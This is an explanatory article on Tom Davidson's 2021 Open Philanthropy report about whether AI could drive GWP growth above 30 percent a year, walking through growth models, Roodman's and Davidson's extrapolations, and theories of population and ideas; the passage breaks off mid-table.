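# Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on whether advanced AI could drive explosive economic growth

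## What the report asked and the economics needed to follow it

Economists measure the size of the world economy by gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services produced in the world in a year. GWP has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, by Tom Davidson, examines whether that rate could rise tenfold before 2100 if AI came to do the work that people do now. Davidson published it on June 25, 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He concluded that "explosive growth", meaning GWP growth above 30 percent a year, is plausible this century but far from certain, and he put its probability above 10 percent.

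### Why a funder wanted to know

Open Philanthropy was already funding work on the risks of advanced AI, and its decisions about how much to spend and on what depended partly on how soon such AI might arrive. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, had written a draft report forecasting the arrival of "transformative AI". In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Cotra described this as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution. She made that precise by tying it to growth, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Davidson restates the definition as AI that drives GWP growth to roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. In her draft, Cotra estimated about a 50 percent chance that it would arrive by 2050 and about an 80 percent chance by 2100.

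Cotra told Filan that defining the technology by its effects avoids disputes over whether it will be one program or many, or whether it can love. However, the definition doesn't specify what the software would look like. She also explained how the timing affects Open Philanthropy's decisions. A good case that transformative AI has a chance of tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years would justify moving money toward AI and placing specific bets, such as on which institutions will build the systems. If there had been no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years, Open Philanthropy would have leaned toward slower investments, such as work with high school students, and talked much less about AI.

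As part of the same program, Open Philanthropy had already published Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, Cotra's draft, an earlier report by Davidson on when human-level AI might arrive, and David Roodman's mathematical model of very long-run economic growth. Davidson's new report took up a possible objection to Cotra's forecast, that 80 percent is a high probability to give an extraordinary claim. Because Cotra had defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, economic evidence alone could in principle refute the forecast. If there were strong reasons to expect 3 percent growth until 2100, transformative AI this century would be ruled out by definition.

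So the question was whether economics gives strong reasons to dismiss such a forecast. That is a weaker test than asking whether explosive growth will happen, and a forecast can pass it and still be much too high. By Cotra's definition, AI could also match people at every job and still not be transformative, if something else held the economy back.

### What 30 percent growth would mean

An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3 percent and about 2.6 years at 30 percent. After ten years, the world economy would be a third larger at 3 percent growth and nearly 14 times as large at 30 percent.

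In a plain-language companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson gives the example of electrification. Between 1880 and 1950, Britain and the United States moved their factories from steam and water power to electricity and wired homes. At ten times the pace, this would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone, released in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk time after ten hours of charging. By 2021, around 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the pace, that change would have taken about four years.

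These examples are demanding because new technology has to be installed as well as invented. A better motor does little for GWP until factories are refitted to use it, so explosive growth requires adoption to speed up along with discovery. Not every field has to speed up equally. Davidson allows that fundamental physics might progress no faster than today, provided that other sectors grow fast enough to make up the total. The term "explosive growth" also doesn't imply a good outcome, which would depend on how the growth affected people and the planet.

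### Capital, labor and technology

Growth economists describe an economy with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

Y = A × K^α × L^β

Here Y is output, L is labor, and K is capital, which includes machines, buildings, computers and other durable things used in production. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor don't account for. Economists often use it as a measure of technology. The exponents α and β set how strongly output responds to capital and labor. Modelers usually assume they add up to 1, so doubling both capital and labor doubles output.

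Doubling capital alone raises output much less, because capital has diminishing returns. Suppose α is 0.4, close to capital's recent share of income, and 100 machines produce 100 units of output. With the same workers and technology, 200 machines produce 132 units, 400 produce 174 and 800 produce 230. The first hundred extra machines add about 0.32 units each, the next two hundred 0.21, and the four hundred after that 0.14.

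Davidson explains diminishing returns with laptops. If someone built a billion excellent laptops and gave them to the workers who would gain most, output would rise. A second billion would still help somewhat, but after ten billion, another billion would make almost no difference because nobody would be left to use them. If the builder could also make AI systems that do anything a person could do with a laptop, the supply of users would no longer be limited, and the returns to building more of both could stay high for much longer. Much of the case for explosive growth is a formal version of this example.

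Diminishing returns limit how much growth investment alone can produce. Each year people invest a fraction s of output Y in new machines, while a fraction δ of the existing stock K wears out, so the stock changes by s × Y − δ × K. More machines mean more output and so more investment, but wear rises in proportion to the number of machines, while output rises more slowly. Eventually all the investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and further growth has to come from more labor or better technology.

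Models differ in how they determine labor and technology. An input is *exogenous* if the modeler sets its path outside the model, for example by using United Nations population projections for the future workforce. It is *endogenous* if the model itself contains an equation for how the input changes, as it almost always does for capital. Most of the forecasts to 2100 that Davidson found treat technology as exogenous and assume that it improves at a constant rate. In the long run, income per person in such a model grows at the same rate the modeler chose for technology, so the model provides no independent evidence that this rate will continue.

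### Ideas and increasing returns

Technology, unlike the other inputs, is what economists call non-rival, which means that using it in one place leaves no less of it for use elsewhere. Every factory can use a new solar panel design at once, while a machine or a worker can be in only one factory at a time. Davidson takes this distinction from the economist Paul Romer's 1990 work.

If every factory in the world were copied along with the people in it, output would double. This would require no new inventions, because the copies could use existing designs. Economists say returns to scale are constant when doubling the inputs exactly doubles output, as it does here. If technology doubled as well, each factory would also produce twice as much, so output would quadruple. Returns to scale are increasing in this case, because doubling all three inputs (factories, people and technology) more than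 doubles output.

For growth to feed on itself, the inputs must also respond to output. An input is *accumulable* if its stock rises when output rises, as the stock of machines does when people invest their income. Population was accumulable as long as more food meant more people. The term is narrower than "endogenous". In a model where richer families have fewer children, population is endogenous but not accumulable.

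An economy with one input, capital (K), shows the effect of increasing returns to accumulable inputs. Suppose output is Y = K^α, capital does not wear out, and the economy invests a fraction s of its output. Capital then grows at the rate s × K^(α − 1).

- If α is below 1, the growth rate falls as capital piles up. This is sub-exponential growth.
- If α is exactly 1, the rate stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth.
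- If α is above 1, the rate itself keeps rising. Growth is super-exponential, and with α at 1.2 every doubling of capital pushes the growth rate up by about 15 percent.

An α of 1.2 becomes a serious possibility when several inputs can be accumulated together, especially if technology is one of them. Nobody thinks that machines alone have an α that high.

Technology is not free, though, and new ideas may get harder to find. Growth models commonly write its progress as

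dA/dt = A^φ × X

where X is research effort, such as the number of scientists, and φ (phi) is the effect of existing technology on further research. Davidson describes two forces behind φ. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, which leaves harder ones for their successors ("fishing out"). They also use earlier inventions, the internet for instance, to do research faster ("standing on shoulders"). There is no obvious reason for the two to cancel.

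Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, A^(φ − 1) × X. If φ equals 1, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a fixed percentage rate. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain takes more research than the last. With φ at 0, the number of researchers has to double every time technology doubles to keep the growth rate steady, and with φ at −1 it has to quadruple. Models with φ below 1 in which research drives growth are called semi-endogenous. In these models, technology can grow steadily only if the number of researchers grows at 1 − φ times the growth rate of technology. With φ at −1, for example, increasing the number of researchers by 3 percent a year sustains technological growth of 1.5 percent a year, and that growth slows if the number of researchers stops rising.

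### How easily machines replace workers

The last concept is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ (sigma), a measure of how easily one replaces the other. The Cobb-Douglas function fixes it at 1. A more general formula lets it vary:

F = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If capital and labor have equal weight and start at one unit each, output is also 1. When capital then increases a hundredfold and labor stays fixed, output rises to only 1.98 with σ at 0.5, to 10 with σ at 1, and to about 30 with σ at 2. With σ at 0.5, labor becomes the bottleneck, and no amount of further capital can take output past 2. With σ at 2, capital produces something even without workers, and each extra unit adds at least a quarter of a unit of output however much capital there already is, so the loop from machines to output to more machines no longer has to die out.

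An elasticity above 1 is a weaker condition than perfect substitution, in which σ is infinite and machines can replace workers at a fixed rate. It requires only that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large one, could replace any given worker. Whether AI could raise the elasticity above 1 in the real economy is an empirical question.

### Three arguments and three outlooks

Davidson makes three arguments for taking explosive growth seriously:

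1. For most of history more ideas led to more output, more people and so to more ideas, and AI that could replace people in both production and research would restart this loop with machines in place of people.
2. Standard growth models, including ones built to explain the steady growth since 1900, often predict explosive growth once capital can replace labor very effectively.
3. Growth has sped up enormously in the past for reasons that nobody fully understands, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration.

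The arguments can fail in different ways. A critic of the ideas loop can deny that it caused the historical acceleration or that AI systems are enough like additional people. The argument from standard models relies on equations under an assumption far outside the conditions they were designed for. Davidson expects the argument from ignorance to appeal most to readers who distrust growth models altogether.

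The report also sets out three competing outlooks, which it calls stories. The *standard story* is based on frontier growth, the growth of income per person in the countries with the most advanced technology, usually represented by the United States. Frontier growth has averaged about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and on this view the rest of the century will look broadly similar. Davidson also applies the label to forecasts of a marked slowdown or a rise to about 4 percent. The *explosive growth story* is based on GWP over the past 10,000 years. The growth rate of GWP rose over that period, and the story extends that pattern to 30 percent a year by 2100. According to the *ignorance story*, we shouldn't be confident in either of the other two, because we don't know why growth rose or why it then steadied at the frontier, and so can't say that it won't rise again.

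Looking only at the raw data, Davidson's view was close to the ignorance story. The standard story deserved more weight for the near future, since its data are more recent and of better quality, and the explosive growth story gained weight over longer periods. Davidson also put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to rule out explosive growth, because they have to reject every theory that makes it plausible, which is hard to do from a position of ignorance. That is a fair reply to someone who puts the chance at zero, but a much weaker one to someone who puts it at 2 percent. Davidson needed the historical record and the growth models to get from "not ruled out" to a particular number.

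## The historical record and what extrapolating it predicts

The standard story assumes that income per person in the United States will keep growing at a steady 2 percent a year. The Great Depression is the only large interruption to that growth since 1870, and by 2016, according to Davidson, income per person was about 14 times its 1870 level. Another 80 years at 2 percent would make Americans about five times richer in 2100 than in 2020. GWP would grow slightly faster, because population is still rising and poorer countries are catching up by adopting technology that richer ones already use.

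Growth in gross world product (GWP) has accelerated over the long run. Annual growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, so a simple extrapolation predicts 30 percent growth within decades.

The underlying data are more uneven than these milestones. In the series that Davidson used, which Roodman compiled for *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), GWP grew by 0.31 percent a year in the eleventh century and then not at all between 1200 and 1400. Growth averaged only 2.2 percent a year between 1913 and 1940, before reaching 4.7 percent in the 1950s. Growth is clearly about a hundred times faster today than it was in 5000 BCE, but it is much harder to establish how smoothly it rose.

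### An equation fitted to 12,000 years

Roodman, Davidson's colleague, fitted one equation to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Leaving out its random part and a tiny term for depreciation, it is

g = s × Y^B

where Y is GWP, g is its growth rate, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth is super-exponential. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 47 percent.

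If B is positive, GWP in the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. When growth is g, that takes 1/(B × g) years, or about 26 years at 7 percent growth. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to 2,000 years of population figures and, apparently as a joke, dated infinite population to Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, so the curve began to fail within a decade of publication.

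Roodman's main technical advance was to build chance into the equation, using mathematics that financial economists had developed to price stock options. Random shocks push growth up or down at every moment, and their effects carry forward, so one plague can delay an economic takeoff by centuries. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) shows 20 simulated histories that all start from conditions in 10,000 BCE. One takes off by 3000 BCE, and others still haven't by 5000 CE. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such runs, a good fit for an equation with four parameters.

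Roodman had hoped that adding randomness to the model would make infinite GWP avoidable, but it made almost no difference. Starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite GWP and odds of about 1 in 10^69 that it never happens. Those odds are meaningful only if the equation is right, because the calculation doesn't include any uncertainty about the equation's form. Davidson used the model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30 percent, and got a median of 2043 with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065.

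Roodman doesn't take the prediction of infinite output literally, because inventions need time to spread and natural resources are finite. When he simulated an economy in which production depletes a resource, output exploded and then collapsed. He thinks the economy's long-run path is unstable and could turn sharply up or down.

A more practical problem is that the equation overestimates current growth. Given 2019 GWP of $73.6 trillion, in 1990 dollars, it predicts growth of about 7 percent, but actual growth was about 3 percent. The equation makes growth depend only on the current size of the economy, so it treats two decades of slow growth as bad luck that should end immediately. Its forecast of explosive growth by 2043 therefore assumes that growth more than doubles right away.

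The forecast date also gets later as new data come in. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median year of infinity was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047. This shift alone makes a range as narrow as 2034 to 2065 hard to defend.

### Starting from the growth rate we actually have

Davidson built a second model, the growth multiplier model, to remove the jump to 7 percent. It keeps the idea that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, but it starts from the observed growth rate. It works like this:

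1. Divide past GWP into periods, each ending when GWP has grown by a fixed factor r. Davidson prefers an r of 1.6. At 3 percent growth, such a period lasts about 16 years.
2. Calculate the average growth rate in each period and divide it by the rate in the period before. The result is a growth multiplier. If growth goes from 2 percent to 3 percent, the multiplier is 1.5.
3. Pick one of these past multipliers at random and multiply the current growth rate by it.
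4. Work out how long GWP takes to grow by another factor of r at the new rate, move forward to that date, and pick again.

Repeating this process many times gives a spread of dates for explosive growth. The process also adds each multiplier it picks to the list, so later picks can repeat it. Davidson suspects this feature is controversial, but removing it doesn't materially change the probability of explosive growth this century.

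A simplified version without the randomness shows the mechanism. Historically, the growth rate has risen by about 40 percent on average each time GWP doubled. Suppose it does exactly that from now on, starting at 3 percent:

| Doubling of GWP | Growth rate | Years it takes | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 23.4 | 23 |
| 2nd | 4.2% | 16.8 | 40 |
| 3rd | 5.9% | 12.1 | 52 |
| 4th | 8.2% | 8.8 | 61 |
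| 5th | 11.5% | 6.4 | 68 |
| 6th | 16.1% | 4.6 | 72 |
| 7th | 22.6% | 3.4 | 76 |

After seven doublings, the growth rate is 31.6 percent and the economy is 128 times its original size. At a steady 3 percent, it would be about nine times larger after the same 76 years. The first two doublings take more than half of that time, which is why the starting rate matters so much. If growth starts at 7 percent under the same rule, it passes 30 percent after five doublings, which take only 30 years. Most of the difference between the results of Davidson's model and Roodman's comes from these different starting rates.

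The random picks spread the dates out unevenly, because a low multiplier delays explosive growth by far more than a high one brings it forward. A multiplier of 2 raises growth from 3 to 6 percent, and the next doubling of GWP then takes 12 years, while a multiplier of 0.5 lowers growth to 1.5 percent, and the next doubling takes 47 years. Every later growth rate also builds on the lower one. When all past multipliers are equally likely, the median first year of explosive growth is 2082, and the 80 percent range runs from 2035 to 2870.

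Recent history may be a better guide to this century than ancient history, so Davidson also lets the user discount older data. He prefers a discount rate of 0.9, which multiplies an observation's weight by 0.9 for each halving of GWP as one goes back in time. This moves the median date for explosive growth to about 2093, with a 10 percent chance by 2036, a 70 percent chance by 2200 and a 15 percent chance that it never happens.

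Discounting delays explosive growth because the recent multipliers are low. In Roodman's series, GWP has grown by a factor of 1.6 five times since about 1956, at average rates of roughly 4.7, 4.4, 2.9, 3.9 and 3.5 percent. Three of the four multipliers between those periods are below 1. The delay depends heavily on how steep the discount is, as Davidson's sensitivity tests show:

| Discount rate | Weight of 1820 data (2000 = 100%) | Delay to median, r = 1.6 | Delay to median, r = 2 |
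|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 74% | 4 years | 1 year |
| 0.9 | 53% | 10 years | 4 years |
| 0.85 | 38% | 21 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 26% | 46 years | 19 years |
| 0.75 | 12% | 89 years | 29 years |
| 0.7 | 5% | 190 years | 34 years |

Davidson considers discount rates of 0.8 or lower unreasonable because they let the last 50 years dominate a forecast over a much longer period. But 0.85 is within his bounds, and with r at 1.6 it already puts the median at about 2103. Whether the forecast makes explosive growth this century more likely than not therefore depends on the choice of discount rate, a judgment that can't be settled by the data. The choice of r matters less. Without discounting, values from 1.05 to 3 move the median by up to ten years either way and the 10th percentile by up to five, although they move the 90th percentile by hundreds of years.

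Davidson's choice to measure changes in growth as ratios has a larger effect. He counts a rise from 2 to 3 percent as a factor of 1.5. If he had counted it as one percentage point, explosive growth would arrive much later. He defends the ratio by analogy with Roodman's equation, in which each doubling of GWP raises growth by the same proportion. The defense is reasonable, but it means the two models are not independent evidence. Davidson's model mostly shows how Roodman's forecast changes when its starting point is corrected.

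Davidson acknowledges that the modeling choices look arbitrary on their own, and he thinks the model overcorrects because some return to the longer-run trend is likely. If AI that can replace workers arrives, he would trust a forecast between the two models; otherwise, he would use the standard story's projections. For someone who expects growth to stay on its current path for three decades, until such AI exists, he would push the undiscounted median back to about 2110.

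### How far to trust the old data

Roodman's GWP figures are population estimates multiplied by estimates of income per person. For 10,000 BCE, he multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Between then and 1500, Roodman had Maddison's income estimates for only two dates, the years 1 and 1000. He filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This produces at least one doubtful result, a fall in income per person from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400. Historians think that average income in Europe instead rose after the Black Death.

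The population figures are less certain than their agreement suggests. Published estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent, partly because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. HYDE, a newer database that climate modelers use, mainly interpolates between the older estimates. Its compilers give error ranges of 1 percent for 2000, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Figures for earlier dates are even less reliable. A 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss estimated that half a million humans were alive 500,000 to a million years ago, but Roodman found that the paper's own inputs imply nearly 10 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss quickly assumed that the paper contained an error.

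Errors of this size barely change the forecasts. When Roodman moved every data point to the bottom of its error range and then to the top, the median year of infinity only shifted between 2050 and 2043. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because growth was certainly much slower in ancient times, and any data set that reflects this will produce a positive B.

The errors matter more for the shape of the curve. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500, which would make most of the apparent acceleration before modern times an artifact. Even taken at face value, Roodman's series shows growth slowing from 0.14 percent a year between 500 and 200 BCE to 0.04 percent a year over the first millennium CE.

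The forecast also depends on when the data start. Davidson refitted Roodman's model to data beginning at seven different dates, from 10,000 BCE to 1800. Every version predicts explosive growth eventually, but the later the data start, the later it comes. The probability of explosive growth by 2100 is above 50 percent if the data start in 1300 or earlier, but not if they start in 1600. Dropping old data discards information, but the model makes explosive growth more likely than not this century only if it is fitted to data from the centuries that historians know least about.

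Roodman also tried other measures. The median year of infinity is 2175 for world population alone, 2028 for GWP per person, and 2065 for income per person in France, his stand-in for the frontier. The last two fits are poor. When he ran those models forward from their ancient starting values, the median path reached infinity before 6600 BCE.

### Where the fit breaks down

Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and then finding the next observation's percentile among the simulated paths. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. But gross world product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than earlier history implied. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles, so recent growth has been slower than the earlier data implied.

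Davidson puts the observations from 1990 onward between the 20th and 30th percentiles and calls this a moderate reason to distrust the model. He also compares the recent slowdown with earlier ones. Growth was slow from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, but the economy grew by a factor of only 1.7. From 1970 to 2020 it grew by a factor of 5.4 without growth speeding up. The recent slowdown is the greater anomaly because growth in Roodman's equation depends on the economy's size, not elapsed time. The equation implies that an economy 5.4 times larger should grow about two and a half times as fast.

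Growth in frontier economies is a bigger problem for the case for explosive growth. Davidson found clear acceleration in data series for the United States, England and France that begin in 1700 or 1800, but very little in series that begin around 1900. Frontier economies have grown 10- to 15-fold over about 120 years at a roughly constant rate, while spending a rising share of their income on research. GWP growth held up better in the twentieth century mainly because poorer countries were catching up, and GWP can't accelerate for long unless the frontier does too. How much this counts against AI-driven explosive growth depends on why the acceleration stopped.

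Extending the data further back in time creates a different problem. When Roodman fitted the model to a million years of GWP, it implied a 98 percent chance that early humanity would never take off, and growth took off in only one of 99 simulated histories. Using data at ten-year intervals after 1950 lowers the probability of never taking off to 61 percent, so the estimate is sensitive to the choice of data. Roodman concludes that either our ancestors were very lucky or the model is substantially incomplete, and he says it surely is incomplete.

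Davidson prefers to start the data in 10,000 BCE because language, which he dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread, and because people couldn't accumulate much capital until they settled in one place. These are good reasons to leave out the earlier data, but they also imply that growth has followed different rules in different eras. Davidson accepts that this might move someone from confidence in explosive growth to ignorance about it, but he doesn't think it is a reason to rule explosive growth out.

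### Steady acceleration or a few steps

If the rules of growth have changed before, a few jumps may describe the record better than one long acceleration. Garfinkel (2020) proposed such a view in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, after reviewing the evidence on premodern growth. As Davidson describes it, the growth rate rose in a single slow step between about 1500 and 1900, with no clear trend before or after. Davidson suggests that this view also needs an earlier step around 10,000 BCE, when farming began. He notes that most economic papers on very long-run growth also emphasize one structural change around the industrial revolution.

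Roodman replied in the comments under Garfinkel's post. He took Garfinkel to have mainly tested and rejected the claim that B equals 1, meaning that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. The economist Michael Kremer had found a value close to that for population in 1993, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes an older GWP series by the economist Brad De Long in similar terms. Roodman argued that the important question is whether B is above zero, because any positive value makes the projected economy go to infinity.

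He is right about the mathematics, but a positive B doesn't settle the dispute. Fitting Roodman's equation to an economy that grew at 0.1 percent a year for thousands of years and switched to 3 percent in 1800 would also give a positive B, because growth was faster when the economy was larger, even though the rate changed only once. Distinguishing a single step from steady acceleration requires knowing whether growth was already rising between 5000 BCE and 1500, and the data for that period are too poor to show it. The best evidence from the better-measured centuries favors a step: Roodman himself found that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's investigation, concluded in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the past data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit with steady acceleration, and said that he was far from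 confident.

A model in which growth speeds up in steps can still predict very fast growth. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modeled two million years of GWP as a sum of exponential growth modes, each with its own constant rate. The modes correspond roughly to toolmaking, farming and industry, and the faster ones started so small that they took far longer to become visible. Hanson projected the next mode from the pattern of past ones and, according to Roodman, suggested that the economy would double in a matter of days, far faster than explosive growth requires. Roodman adds that an endless series of ever faster modes would also reach infinity.

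The step view mainly makes the timing harder to estimate. A simple average of two steps in 12,000 years would put the chance of another in any 80-year period at around 1 percent. The chance is higher if steps come at shrinking intervals, as they do in Hanson's account, but two or three past cases are too few to say by how much. Davidson grants that the step view gives less reason to expect explosive growth by 2100, but he argues that anyone who uses it to rule out explosive growth would have to explain why no more steps will come.

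## Why growth sped up for millennia and then held steady

One theory explains both the long acceleration of growth and the steady growth that followed. Until about 1880, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas, so growth accelerated. Then people in the richest countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose (the demographic transition). Output kept rising but no longer raised the population, and growth stopped speeding up. The theory matters to Davidson's argument because it implies that the acceleration ended for a reason that AI might reverse.

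### Kremer's model of population and ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) builds a simple model from two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until income per person falls to a fixed level at which births only replace deaths. The second is that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on population size, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Everyone can use these inventions because technology is non-rival.

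Output in the model is

Y = A × L^β × T^(1 − β)

where A is technology, L is population, T is a fixed quantity of land and β is labor's exponent. Extra people have less land each, so income per person falls as population rises unless technology improves. To support a larger population at the same income, technology has to rise in proportion to L^(1 − β). If β is two thirds, doubling the population takes a 26 percent improvement in technology.

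In the simplest case, technology grows at the rate c × L, where c is each person's research productivity and L is the population. Population then grows at the rate c × L / (1 − β), so a population twice as large grows twice as fast. If this pattern continued, population would reach infinity in finite time.

Kremer also used a more general research equation, which he took from the economist Charles Jones:

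dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^φ

Here λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work and above 1 if they make one another more productive. The growth rate of population is now proportional to L raised to the power λ − (1 − β)(1 − φ). Growth accelerates if that power is positive. When φ is below 1, this means

β > 1 − λ/(1 − φ)

The condition compares two effects of a larger population. Doubling the population doubles the number of inventors, but technology must already have improved to feed everyone, and each further percentage gain may be harder to find. Suppose λ is 1 and φ is −2.1, a value implied by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' data on modern American research. Growth then speeds up only if labor's exponent, β, exceeds about 0.68. If β is two thirds, technology must improve by 26 percent to support the doubled population, which makes the next percentage gain about twice as hard and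 cancels out the effect of the extra inventors. If β is 0.9, technology only has to improve by 7 percent, further gains become 24 percent harder, and growth speeds up by about 60 percent.

Davidson finds an exponent above two thirds plausible, because land's share of output is one minus the exponent, and Kremer considered one third a generous estimate of that share. But acceleration stops when land's share is almost exactly one third. The condition for acceleration holds comfortably only if land's share was well below one third, or if φ used to be higher than it is in modern data.

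Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. In his main regressions, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. His direct estimates of the power of L ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, so growth rose roughly in proportion to population. A φ of −2.1 doesn't fit this well, since it gives a power of only 0.69 even with β at 0.9. Kremer combined the historical pattern with modern growth rates and arrived at a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2.

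These regressions have the same weakness as Roodman's fit to GWP, because a few large jumps in growth would also produce a positive relationship. Kremer replied that the trend predates industry. Population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.073 percent a year from then to 1600, though both figures rely on the uncertain ancient estimates. His reply to the idea that technology accelerates by itself, whatever the population, was stronger. To match the record, φ would have to be about 4. Technology would then have grown eight times as fast after it doubled following the Second World War, which did not happen.

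### Five regions cut off by the sea

Comparing places with different populations would be a better test, but modern countries are unsuitable because ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich despite its small population because it can use inventions from everywhere.

The end of the last ice age made a more useful comparison possible. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer assumed that all five regions began with similar technology and the same number of people per square kilometer, so the larger ones had more potential inventors.

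By 1500, the five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and bone needles, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area had no bearing on technology, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

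Kremer also used the simple model to predict population densities in 1500, after choosing its parameter to match the Old World:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Estimated people per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

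The predictions for Australia and Tasmania are close to the estimates, but the one for the Americas is less than a sixth of its estimate. Kremer could raise that prediction to about 0.2 by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BCE and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

The larger problem is that the comparison has only five observations, and odds of 1 in 120 are evidence only against pure chance. Large landmasses differ from small islands in more than their number of inventors. Davidson points out that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia, which alone might explain why farming didn't begin in Australia first. Kremer's basic model also can't explain why Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools, because technology never declines in it. The comparison supports a link between population and technology, but it doesn't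 show how much of the difference in technology came from more people having ideas.

Other economists explain the takeoff without this loop. In a 2002 model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, technology improves until firms find it profitable to switch to production that needs less land, and growth then rises. Garfinkel doubts that new ideas were the main driver of growth before the industrial revolution. Davidson thinks the loop probably played an important role, but that structural changes around the industrial revolution mattered too.

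### How the loop broke

According to Galor and Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997), population growth accounted for about two thirds of output growth in Western Europe between 1500 and 1820, but only a fifth between 1929 and 1990. Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875. In England, annual births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Meanwhile, average schooling in England and Wales rose from 5.2 years for people born in the mid-1850s to 9.1 years for those born around 1900.

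The fuller version of Kremer's model produces such a transition in three stages:

1. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so income per person gradually rises above subsistence.
2. Higher income at first makes population grow faster, which speeds up technology further.
3. Eventually technology improves too quickly for population to keep up. Income passes the level beyond which richer families have fewer children, and population growth falls.

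Charles Jones's 2001 model is similar, as Davidson describes it. People divide their time between producing goods, doing research and raising children, and above a certain income they choose more work and fewer children. Population growth then settles at a positive rate, which Jones sets by assumption, and income growth becomes steady. Jones matched the sudden rise in living standards around the industrial revolution better when he added institutional shocks that raised the share of income paid to researchers. This suggests that the loop doesn't fully explain that rise.

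In Galor and Weil's model, the speed of technological change triggers the transition, whatever the level of income. Children can learn farming methods by watching their parents when those methods hardly change, but faster change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. This also stabilizes growth, because faster growth leads to smaller families, which slow growth down, while slower growth leads to larger ones.

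In *Fertility and Growth*, Galor (2012) reviews several other triggers that economists have proposed. Any of them could end the acceleration if it stopped higher output from raising the population. Which trigger was responsible matters more for predicting future growth, because in Galor and Weil's model a slowdown would encourage people to have more children again. Davidson doubts that they would, since the United Nations expects fertility to keep falling.

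The timing fits the theory reasonably well. Growth in American income per person has been steady since about 1870, close to when fertility began to fall in rich countries. Fertility fell later in poorer countries, so world population growth didn't peak until 1968, which helps explain why GWP kept accelerating for longer than frontier income. But Davidson advises some caution, because the models are fairly complex and the economists who built them already knew how the twentieth century had gone and chose mechanisms to match it.

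### Did research simply get harder?

Alternatively, the acceleration may have ended because people had already found the easy ideas. Jones chose a φ of 0.5 as the best fit to the last 10,000 years, far above the −2.1 implied by modern American data. If φ fell that much, the drop might explain the end of the acceleration without any change in family size.

Kremer's equations show why Davidson rejects this as the main explanation. The table takes λ as 1 and compares a population that rises with output to one that grows by 1 percent a year whatever happens to output:

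| φ | If population rises with output, growth accelerates when labor's exponent is above | If population grows by 1% a year regardless, technology settles at annual growth of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0% |
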